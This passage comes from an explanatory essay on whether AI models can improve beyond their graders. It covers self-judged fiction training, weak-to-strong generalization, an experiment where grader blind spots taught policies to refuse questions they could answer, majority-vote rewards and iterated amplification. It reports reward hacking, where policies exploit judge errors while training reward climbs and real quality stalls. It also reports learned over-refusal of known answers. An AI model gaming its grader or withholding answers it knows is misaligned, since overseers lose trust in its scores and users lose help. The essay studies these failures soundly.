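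The gap can disappear because the answers no longer differ in quality. This may mean the policy has succeeded. A policy that is right 97% of the time has a diversity of only 0.06, and the same judge would add 1.5 points. But diversity also disappears if the policy settles on one mediocre way of answering. The gap can also disappear when the answers still differ but the judge can no longer tell which are better, and its ranking skill falls to zero. If the policy has found answers that exploit the judge's errors, ranking skill becomes negative and further training makes the policy worse.

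Motwani and colleagues also prove that a small enough training step raises average quality in proportion to the gap. Their proof covers an idealised algorithm that GRPO only approximates, and it requires the current policy to have a positive gap at each step. A gap measured before training therefore doesn't show that the hundredth step will help.

### A writer trained by its earlier self

They used this analysis to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short stories. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model. For each prompt, the model in training wrote eight stories, and the judge compared every pair on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. A story's reward on a criterion was the share of the other seven stories that it beat. The average reward across the eight stories is always one half, so the model can't push all its scores towards the maximum, as it can when a judge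 rates each story separately.

Training began with a single criterion and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion counted for half of the reward, and the earlier ones shared the rest. The researchers chose this schedule because models trained on one criterion for 200 steps kept improving on that criterion, but their overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

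The researchers compared versions with and without each of the two features. For fiction, another model, GPT-5.2, compared each trained model's stories with the starting model's. The researchers also applied the method to medical questions and tested it on the full HealthBench set and on a subset whose criteria several physicians had confirmed.

| Training method | Fiction: wins against starting model | HealthBench gain, full set | HealthBench gain, confirmed subset |
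|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate ratings | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Criteria in stages, separate ratings | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Criteria in stages, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Most of the gain came from pairwise comparison in fiction and from the stages in medicine. Motwani and colleagues suggest that it is easy to check whether a single answer lists a treatment's side effects, whereas the quality of a plot is easier to judge by comparing it with another.

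The version with a fixed rubric and separate ratings stopped improving early, at a win rate of 55% to 65%, while its training reward kept rising almost to the maximum. Some of its stories contained stray fragments of other languages. The full method was still improving after 1,000 steps.

Three professional annotators, who didn't know which model had written which story, each compared 500 pairs of stories. They preferred the trained policy's stories 70.5% of the time. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the annotators had no part in the training. Model judges gave less consistent results. On a separate benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus gave the trained policy a slightly lower average rubric score than the starting model (40.0 against 40.8), but preferred its stories in 59% of direct comparisons.

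The judge in this experiment was the starting model itself, so the policy learned to write better stories than its judge could. This refutes the competence version of the objection if that version means a policy can't outperform its grader at the task. However, the trained policy still won only 40% of comparisons with a model twice its size, up from 12% before training, and 28% with a model more than three times its size.

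Whether the policy improved without outside help is a separate question that depends on who wrote the rubric. Motwani and colleagues say their method needs no human annotations or stronger teacher, but they acknowledge that it requires a hand-specified rubric. The 13 criteria for fiction are familiar writing advice, such as "Show, Don't Tell", and do not mention any particular story, but they are still an outside signal. A model has probably read such advice many times, but the rubric determines which differences between two stories its judgments reward. The researchers also chose the 100-step interval by measuring overall story quality, which the training rewards did not include.

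The outside signal is stronger in the medical experiment. The researchers built those 13 criteria partly from HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics, then tested the policy on HealthBench, so some of the gain may come from learning what that test rewards. The versions with a fixed rubric had outside help too, so the rubric alone can't explain why introducing criteria in stages worked better. But every version used a rubric, so it remains unclear how much the same judge could have improved the policy without one.

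### Where there is little to select

Recalling facts is the standard example of a task where judging is no easier than producing. A model that doesn't know a country's capital can't work it out, and checking a proposed answer seems to require the same fact. Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 trivia questions. Their largest model answered 41% correctly, but selecting among its answers changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point, and smaller models did no better.

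Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that this account is too simple. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could state it. This gap between recognition and recall opened during training and usually closed with more training, as recall caught up.

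Facts about the real world followed a similar pattern. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. More reasoning did not meaningfully change overall accuracy on either task. For winning lottery numbers, which few texts repeat, models never became reliable at both recall and recognition.

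If those rates held for the model's own answers, selection would raise its accuracy on the basketball scores from 50% to 87%, but that estimate is probably far too optimistic. The researchers supplied the incorrect scores, and a model may be much less likely to reject its own wrong answers because it already finds them plausible. This could explain why Song and colleagues, who had models judge their own answers, found almost no gap. An accuracy of 50% may also mean that the model always gives the right score for half of the games and never for the other half, in which case selecting from more samples would not improve accuracy.

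A related weakness appears when the judge can't answer the question. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected human verdicts on the correctness of model answers to questions that included finance and business. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the work, which covers 1,200 answers, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer, and their verdicts came much closer to people's when they had human-written reference answers. A judge with a reference answer only has to compare two texts. The reference also comes from outside the models, so with this remedy, one can no longer claim that the models improved on their own.

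A judge can perform well on average and still fail on the problems where a policy most needs help. Gupta and Joshi report a judge that rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of a set of problems but 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. Many questions have no shortcut like multiplying the proposed factors, so the judge has to solve the problem to check the solution. On those questions, ranking answers takes much the same ability as producing them.

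Even a perfect judge can only select from answers that the policy produces. In Rad and colleagues' equation, an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. A very low starting probability is almost as bad in practice. If a policy gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will include it less than 1% of the time, and in all the other groups a perfect judge gives every answer the same score.

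Huang and colleagues make this precise for sharpening with a *coverage coefficient*:

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the top-rated answer)

They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers from the starting model and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to C. Hard questions dominate this average. If the top-rated answer has a probability of 1 in 5 on half the questions and 1 in 1,000 on the rest, C is about 500. An algorithm that deliberately tries unfamiliar answers can sometimes do better, provided what it learns from one answer carries over to others.

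A policy that learns a method on easy problems may also begin to solve harder ones that it never solved before, and the judge can then reward those answers too. Song and colleagues considered this possibility but saw no sign of it in their experiments. After several rounds of self-selection, their models were more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. The models had probably failed to recognise some rare correct answers, so training made those answers even rarer and left later rounds with less to select from.

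## What a trained model takes over from a grader that makes mistakes

The pattern of a grader's mistakes can matter more than their number. In the experiments on selection, reversing the rewards on 40% of the training questions did little harm, but consistently rewarding the word "python" ruined the policy's accuracy. If the mistakes have no pattern, a trained model can become more accurate than the judgments it learned from.

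### Errors that cancel

This is easiest to see in a simpler kind of training, in which one model, the *teacher*, labels examples and another, the *student*, learns to reproduce the labels. Suppose a teacher gives four answers scores that average 7, though each answer has a true quality of 6. The student can't tell the four apart, so it has to give them all the same score, and the score that best fits the teacher's labels is their average, 7.

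| Answer | True quality | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

On average the teacher scores answers one point too high, and the student learns to do the same. The rest of the teacher's error varies from answer to answer and cancels out. The student ends up more accurate than its labels because it couldn't fit that variation. If it could tell the answers apart and trained until it reproduced every score, it would make the same errors as the teacher.

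Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with real models at OpenAI. They trained large models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. To measure success, they compared each student with an identical model trained on correct labels:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

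In a test on photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. A student model trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2% accuracy, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points, or 42%, of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the student trained on correct labels.

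On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. When the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward models do this same task, so the weakest result was on the task closest to grading.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned much of what it needs, and that the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. If so, the student's extra accuracy comes from its earlier training, which is consistent with the information version of the objection.

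The researchers also compared teachers that were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. In one experiment, the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce the teacher's errors and was barely more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers replaced those errors with an equal number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. With ordinary teachers, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller students did. But the researchers warn that human errors may be easier for future models to copy, because models learn from human writing.

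### A bound on the student's gain

In the table, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by 2.5, which is also the average squared disagreement between them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the gain is always at least this large:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

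The two errors and the disagreement are all average squared differences. The theorem makes no assumptions about the teacher but three about the student. The rules the student can learn must include the correct one. They must also form a convex set, meaning that the student can learn any weighted average of two rules it can learn. The set is convex if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. Finally, the student must find the rule in this set that is closest to the teacher's.

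The proof treats each rule as a point in space. The student is the point in the convex set nearest to the teacher, and the correct rule is another point in the same set. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the correct rule form an angle of at least 90°. If the angle were smaller, the student could get closer to the teacher by moving slightly towards the correct rule, so it wouldn't be the nearest point. The square of the side opposite this angle is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which gives the inequality.

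In Charikar and colleagues' tests on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the student's gain in accuracy over its teacher was close to the disagreement between them. When they made the better model the teacher, the disagreement instead matched the student's loss of accuracy. Disagreement between a policy and its grader is therefore evidence of progress only if there is already reason to think that the policy can represent the right answers. The theorem also guarantees no gain for a student that can copy its teacher perfectly, because the disagreement is then zero.

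*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to classification. This version requires a student that combines many simple classifiers and a training objective that measures the difference between student and teacher in the reverse of the usual direction. With about 100 classifiers, the student's gain over the teacher closely followed their disagreement on language and image data.

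Two papers from 2026 give more detail on when the errors cancel. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a student and a teacher that use the same kind of linear model. The student outperforms the teacher only if the number of teacher-labelled examples is in a middle range, because it learns too little about the task from too few and reproduces the teacher's noise if given too many. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that the gain can be large in some simple networks, where the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. Halving the teacher's error would then cut the student's to a quarter. They also identify conditions under which the student does not improve at all.

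In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can filter out a teacher's random variation, but anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits the student's performance. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives an example with two cases in which the teachers' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 when the teachers' largest errors are of a kind the student can't represent, and 6 when the student can represent them. A developer therefore can't tell how good the trained model will be from the grader's accuracy alone.

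### An experiment with 814 training runs

In all of this work, the student copies labels. A policy in reinforcement learning only receives scores for answers it has written itself, so its grader's errors might affect it differently. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested this by training policies with many graders and examining what each policy did on new questions.

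The policies were two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They answered short factual questions without looking anything up, and they could say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three collections, and the policy saw each question about five times. The researchers then tested it on about 750 other questions from the same collection.

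One grader was the answer key. Five others were openly available models about the same size as the policies, given only the question and the answer to be graded. Two more were Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, and one of the small models with the reference answer added to its prompt. Yue and Vance also built artificial graders whose errors they placed by hand.

Each small judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set the minimum probability for accepting it. With a threshold of 0.5, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer almost everything. The researchers had to make the judges stricter to teach a policy when to say "I don't know". At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

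The table gives results for Llama on PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works. *True reward* is the training reward recalculated with the correct answers and multiplied by 100. The last column gives the share of questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly before training and refused to answer afterwards.

| Grader | True reward | "I don't know" | Former capitals refused |
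|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | not reported | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen judge with reference answer | 85.9 | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, threshold of 0.5 | 81.7 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the answer key | 81.0 | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen judge, accepting about 35% | 69.0 | 61% | 98% |

### What the policy learned from verdicts on single answers

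The policies memorised many of the wrong answers that their lenient judges accepted. On training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than the other judges to accept wrong answers from the policy it had trained, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. By the end of training, an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers accepted 83–85% of its policies' wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance.

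Correct verdicts had just as little effect on new questions. The benchmark was a simple rule applied to the untrained policy. The policy answered each new question 32 times, then said "I don't know" on the questions where its attempts agreed least and gave its usual answer on the rest. It said "I don't know" as often as the trained policy it was being compared with. If a trained policy had learned from its grader's verdicts which answers to trust, it should have beaten this rule. Averaged over the policies and question collections, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Those trained with Sonnet's verdicts scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the verdicts of the judge that had the reference answers scored 1.0 above it, but neither advantage was statistically clear.

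The averages could hide facts learned on some questions and lost on others, so Yue and Vance also followed individual questions. Per hundred new questions, training with the answer key turned 1.5 wrong answers into right ones and 1.3 right answers into wrong ones. Some of these changes happen whatever the grader knows. Training with a grader that had no knowledge of its own corrected 0.8 answers and made 1.1 wrong. Compared with that grader, the net gain was 0.4 points higher with the answer key, 0.8 with Sonnet and 1.2 with the judge that had the reference answers, so a grader's knowledge corrected about one answer per hundred new questions.

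This counts against the hope that a knowledgeable grader will pass on its facts through rewards. It also counts against the competence version of the objection, because the grader's mistakes about individual answers spread just as slowly.

### What the policy learned from verdicts on a kind of question

A *blind spot* is a kind of question or answer that a grader systematically misjudges. The strict Qwen judge had one for questions about the capitals of former states. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for such a capital. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

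Before training, Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states that did not appear in its training questions. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, including the Roman Empire and South Vietnam. It refused only 1% of questions about the capitals of present-day countries.

The judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the strict setting accepted only answers rated above 98%. With a threshold that high, the judge's slightly lower confidence about old states than new ones was enough to make it reject answers about the old states while accepting answers about the new ones.

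Llama could still name the capitals, too. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" to force an answer, it gave the right one for about 94% of the capitals it had previously declined to name. Training had changed how often it answered far more than which capitals it could name.

To check that the rejected answers caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only the 12 verdicts on former states. With a list about as lenient as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. With a stricter list, it refused 31% when none of the 12 was rejected, 85% when four were and 97% when all were. Individual runs varied considerably (the 31% comes from two runs, at 9% and 54%), but rejecting more of the 12 answers led to more refusals with both lists.

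Strictness accounts for part of the loss. When the researchers graded with the answer key but rejected correct answers at random until the policies abstained as often as those trained with the strict judges, Llama refused about half of the former capitals and Qwen about a fifth. But random rejections don't produce the sharp boundary between former and present-day states. The judges' effect also appeared at more lenient settings. When the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 42% of the former capitals, compared with about 5% after equally strict random rejections.

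The policies also exaggerated differences in how their judges treated different kinds of question. One strict judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained on its judgments refused 89% of questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day ones. The reward partly explains this. "I don't know" receives 0.5, while answering receives an average of 0.16 for former states and 0.54 for present-day ones. A policy that distinguishes only between these two kinds of question therefore gets the most reward by refusing every question about former states and answering every question about present-day ones. But a simple rule based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges, so other factors must also matter.

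The same problem occurred with a second kind of question. When asked "In what country is X?" about places it had been able to identify reliably, Llama refused 83% of the time after training with strict judges, 42% after training with equally strict random rejections, and 3% after training with the answer key.

Ordinary monitoring would miss such losses. Policies trained on the judges' verdicts withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained on random rejections and abstained equally often. The judges changed which questions the policies refused but had little effect on how many, so a developer would notice the losses only by breaking the refusals down by kind of question.

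### Why a jury didn't help

Averaging several teachers should help if their errors are independent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) recommends using groups of teachers for this reason. Yue and Vance tried a jury of five judges that accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The jury told right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members. But when the researchers set it to accept 35% of answers, it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers about former states. The policies trained on its judgments refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known.

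The judges came from different developers but made many of the same mistakes. When a strict judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Voting removes errors that only one or two judges make, but not those most of them share.

A less strict jury might have done better. If it had accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a middle setting, it would have rejected only two of the 12 answers for one policy and four for the other, but the researchers didn't train a policy with such a jury.

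An answer key can also cause damaging errors. In NQ-open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, the reference answers were so narrow that the key rejected 37–39% of the correct answers from the models being trained. These rejections occurred across all kinds of questions. Llama learned to answer "I don't know" to 70% of new questions and scored slightly below the untrained model. Qwen gave that answer to every question in four of six runs.

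Errors without a pattern can therefore still do harm, because they cancel only if they go in both directions, as the errors in the teacher's scores did in the table. Suppose a policy is right 70% of the time on some kind of question, and the key rejects 35% of its right answers and all of its wrong ones. The key then accepts 0.70 × 0.65, or 45.5%, of its answers, so "I don't know" gets more reward on average than answering, even though most of the answers are right.

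### The policy's own majority vote as the grader

If so little of a grader's knowledge reaches new questions, a grader with no knowledge might do almost as well. Yue and Vance had the untrained policy answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 attempts agreed, the researchers treated the shared answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". They fixed these verdicts before training, without using a judge or correct answers.

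Across both policies and all three collections, this grader raised the average true reward from 66.7 to 69.9, which is 0.2 points less than the answer key did (with uncertainty from 1.1 points less to 0.7 more). The policies refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known, far fewer than after training with a strict judge. Sonnet's policies scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on their own votes, so knowledge still had some value.

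Grading by a vote among the policy's own attempts matched or beat grading by the answer key, or came within 0.7 points of it, in five of the six combinations of policy and question collection. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, where the vote led to a score 3.4 points lower. Qwen was overconfident on these questions. When 20 to 25 of its 32 attempts agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time. The grader rewarded these answers, and Qwen learned to answer nearly everything. The gap disappeared in two runs that required 27 matching attempts.

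A developer can't detect this overconfidence from the votes alone. Yue and Vance found it by checking a sample of answers against the truth, and neither the Qwen judge nor the other policy would have revealed it. The method therefore needs no labels until someone has to choose how many attempts must agree, and then it needs a small outside signal.

The gain itself is consistent with the information version of the objection. The untrained policy could already identify its doubtful answers by answering 32 times and comparing the results. Training enabled it to do this in a single attempt, much like the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe.

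### Majority votes in mathematics

Majority votes have produced much larger gains in mathematics. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without using the answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The policy wrote 64 solutions to each question, and the most frequent final answer served as the answer key. A solution earned 1 if it reached that answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy could not abstain.

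| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mixed mathematics) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

The policies even outperformed the starting model's majority vote. A smaller model's average accuracy on AMC ended more than 20 points above that of its majority vote before training. This was possible because Zuo and colleagues took a new vote at every step, so the labels improved along with the policy, whereas Yue and Vance's verdicts never changed. The improvement also carried over to tests the policy hadn't trained on, so the policy wasn't only memorising answers to particular questions.

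At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 5 and eight solutions end in 3, 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8. The vote picks 3, but the solutions ending in 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8 correctly get a reward of zero, so five of the eight rewards are correct.

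This explanation is less reassuring than it looks, because training in the example makes the wrong answer 3 more likely and the right answer 5 less likely, however many of the other rewards are correct. In Rad and colleagues' theory, J is negative for this question because the grader accepts some of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. The gains probably come mostly from questions where the vote was right and from methods that also work on other questions.

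Some of the improvement may also come from changes in the form of the answers. On the easiest of MATH-500's five levels, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the starting model may often have run out of space before giving a final answer. On the hardest level, where form should matter less, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

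Later papers examine what happens when a wrong answer wins the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most frequent answer to a hard question may reflect a systematic bias, and that voting discards all information about the other answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer then earns rewards and gains votes from round to round. It proposes checking answers with an outside tool. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Yue and Vance avoided this feedback by fixing the votes in advance, but they also gave up the labels that improve during training, which made Zuo and colleagues' gains so large.

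### Why so little knowledge reached new questions

The small effect of a grader's knowledge is consistent with the gains from selection, such as those of the policy that learned to write better stories than its judge. A reward can only favour answers that the policy already gives, and learning the capital of one country reveals nothing about the capital of another. On a new question, the policy answers without the grader, using only its own memory and confidence.

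A reward can favour methods that the policy can use again without the grader. A policy rewarded for factoring one number by Fermat's method can use the method on the next number. Likewise, a policy rewarded for following advice such as "Show, Don't Tell" can apply it to any story.

Yue and Vance found a similar effect even on their factual questions. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered NQ-open questions in full sentences, and its answers were about twice as long as before. About a third of the answers that had been wrong were now right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. The researchers attribute this to the new form of the answers rather than to knowledge gained from the judge. In all eight runs, training with an artificial grader that rewarded long answers also made answers to new questions longer. A preference for a certain form can apply to any question,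 so such preferences spread much more easily than facts.

For essays and research reports, this suggests that a judge's general preferences will matter more than its knowledge of particular facts. Good general advice could spread quickly, and so could a blind spot for some style or subject. Yue and Vance trained models only on short factual questions, so their experiments support this only indirectly. They also looked for a blind spot in open-ended work by having two judges score answers to 1,200 harmless requests in ten categories. The rejections weren't concentrated in any category, so there was no blind spot to pass on.

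The result also depends on the training method. A KL penalty of 0.2, five times the weight used in *DeepSeekMath*, kept the policies close to the starting models. Training with this penalty changed 8–17% of the answers to new questions, compared with 22–94% without it. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy fell by about half. The finding that training left the policies' knowledge almost intact therefore applies only to training with a strong penalty. In 446 more runs with three smaller models, blind spots still spread to new questions, but more weakly. Each comparison rests on only two to six runs, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a policy the size of the leading models.

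## Giving the grader more time and help: amplification and distillation

In most of the experiments on selection and imitation, the grader stayed the same while the policy learned from it. A developer can also improve the grader by giving it more time, copies of itself or other help, which is called *amplification*. An amplified grader is slow and takes a lot of compute, so the developer may then train a fast model to reproduce its output, which is called *distillation*. If the fast model is better than the one the developer started with, the developer can repeat the process with it.

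Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) gives an example in which someone asks a model whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and it answers "I don't know". The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar. The model answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The model had both facts but didn't combine them to answer the direct question. After training on many answers of this kind, it might make such comparisons by itself.

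### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a training algorithm that repeats this process. They write H for a human expert and X for the model. Each round has four steps:

1. H receives a question and asks a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H and X repeat this several times.
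3. H combines the partial answers into an answer to the original question.
4. A training algorithm adjusts X so that it gives H's answer directly.

To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and then produces the training data.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by relying on X for the simple parts, and X learns to copy those answers too. The method needs neither a reward nor an answer key, because the goal is implicit in how H splits questions and combines answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), this builds a training signal from scratch, whereas the related method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero reinforces a signal that already exists.

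The researchers tested the algorithm on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of H. In one task, X received a table showing where each of 64 items moves, and had to output an item's position after, for example, 13 moves. The program queried X for the item's position after 6 moves, then for the position 6 moves after that, and looked up the last move in the table. The other tasks were to evaluate a variable at the end of a chain of definitions, add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label of the group a point belongs to.

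On all five tasks, X learned almost as fast as the same kind of model trained on correct answers, although it used about twice as much computation per question. Amplification required only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of examples for training on correct answers.

X therefore learned to answer questions that nobody had answered for it. But the program always split the questions correctly, and when it looked up a basic fact, such as one move in the table, it received the true value rather than X's guess. These are outside signals, and together they determine the right answer to every question. As with factoring 8,633, training added the skill of working out the answer. The experiments don't show whether people can split up messier questions, such as which of two designs for a transit system is better.

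### The same reasoner with more time

It is easier to see how a process that starts from a human could exceed human abilities if we ignore distillation and suppose that each round of amplification doubles the time one person has to answer a question. Someone who starts with a day would have 1,024 days after ten rounds and about 45 years after fourteen.

Suppose this person is a chemist. With one day per question, the chemist will do better than a lawyer on chemistry and worse on contracts, so no single round is the point where "human level" is reached. With 45 years per question, the chemist could study contract law for longer than many lawyers have practiced it. At each step, the standard is the answer the same reasoner would give with more time, and nobody else has to know that answer in advance.

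In practice, the extra time comes from many copies that each work briefly. The argument therefore depends on *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that people can divide hard thinking into small, explicit pieces, each manageable for someone who sees little of the rest. Distillation complicates the argument further, because a model may learn some of the reasoner's skills well and others badly.

The result also depends on who or what H is. A person of average mathematical ability might never prove Fermat's Last Theorem, however many copies worked on it, though the process doesn't have to start with an average person. According to Christiano, under some simple assumptions, endless amplification approaches one final policy, which is defined by H's behaviour and the chosen way of amplifying it, although no computer could calculate it exactly. In the competence version of the objection, the limit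 then becomes what the grader would conclude after unlimited consultation with copies of itself, rather than what it can judge today.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019) presents AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, as a proof of concept for amplification and distillation. The program learns to suggest promising moves and to estimate who will win. Before each move, it uses both abilities to look ahead in a search of 1,600 steps, which corresponds to amplification. Training then teaches it to suggest the moves the search chose without searching, which corresponds to distillation. The improved suggestions make the next search stronger.

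However, every game of Go ends with a winner determined by the rules. If the program overrates some kind of position, its later estimates and the final result will expose the mistake. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, Alex Mennen (2018) points out that without such correction, a program with arbitrary estimates would use its search to become very good at reaching worthless positions. Mennen argues that distillation can lose some of what the search found, as long as the next amplification makes up for the loss.

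Amplification on open-ended questions has no final score, so its gains depend on breaking the questions down correctly. Suppose the program in the table task used a faulty rule that left out the extra move whenever the number of moves was odd. X would then learn to report where an item is after 8 moves when asked about 13, because the mistake also affects the smaller questions. No internal check would reveal the error. The researchers made the questions harder whenever X matched at least 85% of the amplified answers, and X could meet that standard just as easily with the faulty rule. In a discussion comparing amplification with AlphaGo Zero, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. This partly motivated the 2018 experiments.

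The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), made the same point with an imaginary network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. A developer could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second network for longer, and repeat. But if the original network would eventually stop improving, however long it ran, this procedure couldn't get past that limit, and no outside measure would show whether play was getting better or worse.

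Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected even humans with little time each to converge eventually on good enough answers. The 2018 experiments can't settle this disagreement, because the program they used already had a correct method for every question.

### How errors grow with the number of parts

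Even a sound decomposition can fail if the parts are unreliable. Suppose H splits a question in two, splits each half again, and continues for ten levels, which gives 1,024 parts. If each part is 99% reliable and the answer depends on all of them, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99 to the power of 1,024, or about 0.003%.

Voting helps a great deal. If three copies answer each part and H takes the majority, a wrong answer wins only if at least two copies err:

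3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

| Copies answering each part | Error per part | Chance that all 1,024 parts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |

With five copies, the whole answer is as reliable as a single part was at the start. But this calculation assumes that the copies err independently. If one part in 1,000 leads every copy to the same wrong answer, the chance that the 1,024 parts include no such part is only 36%, and extra votes can't raise it.

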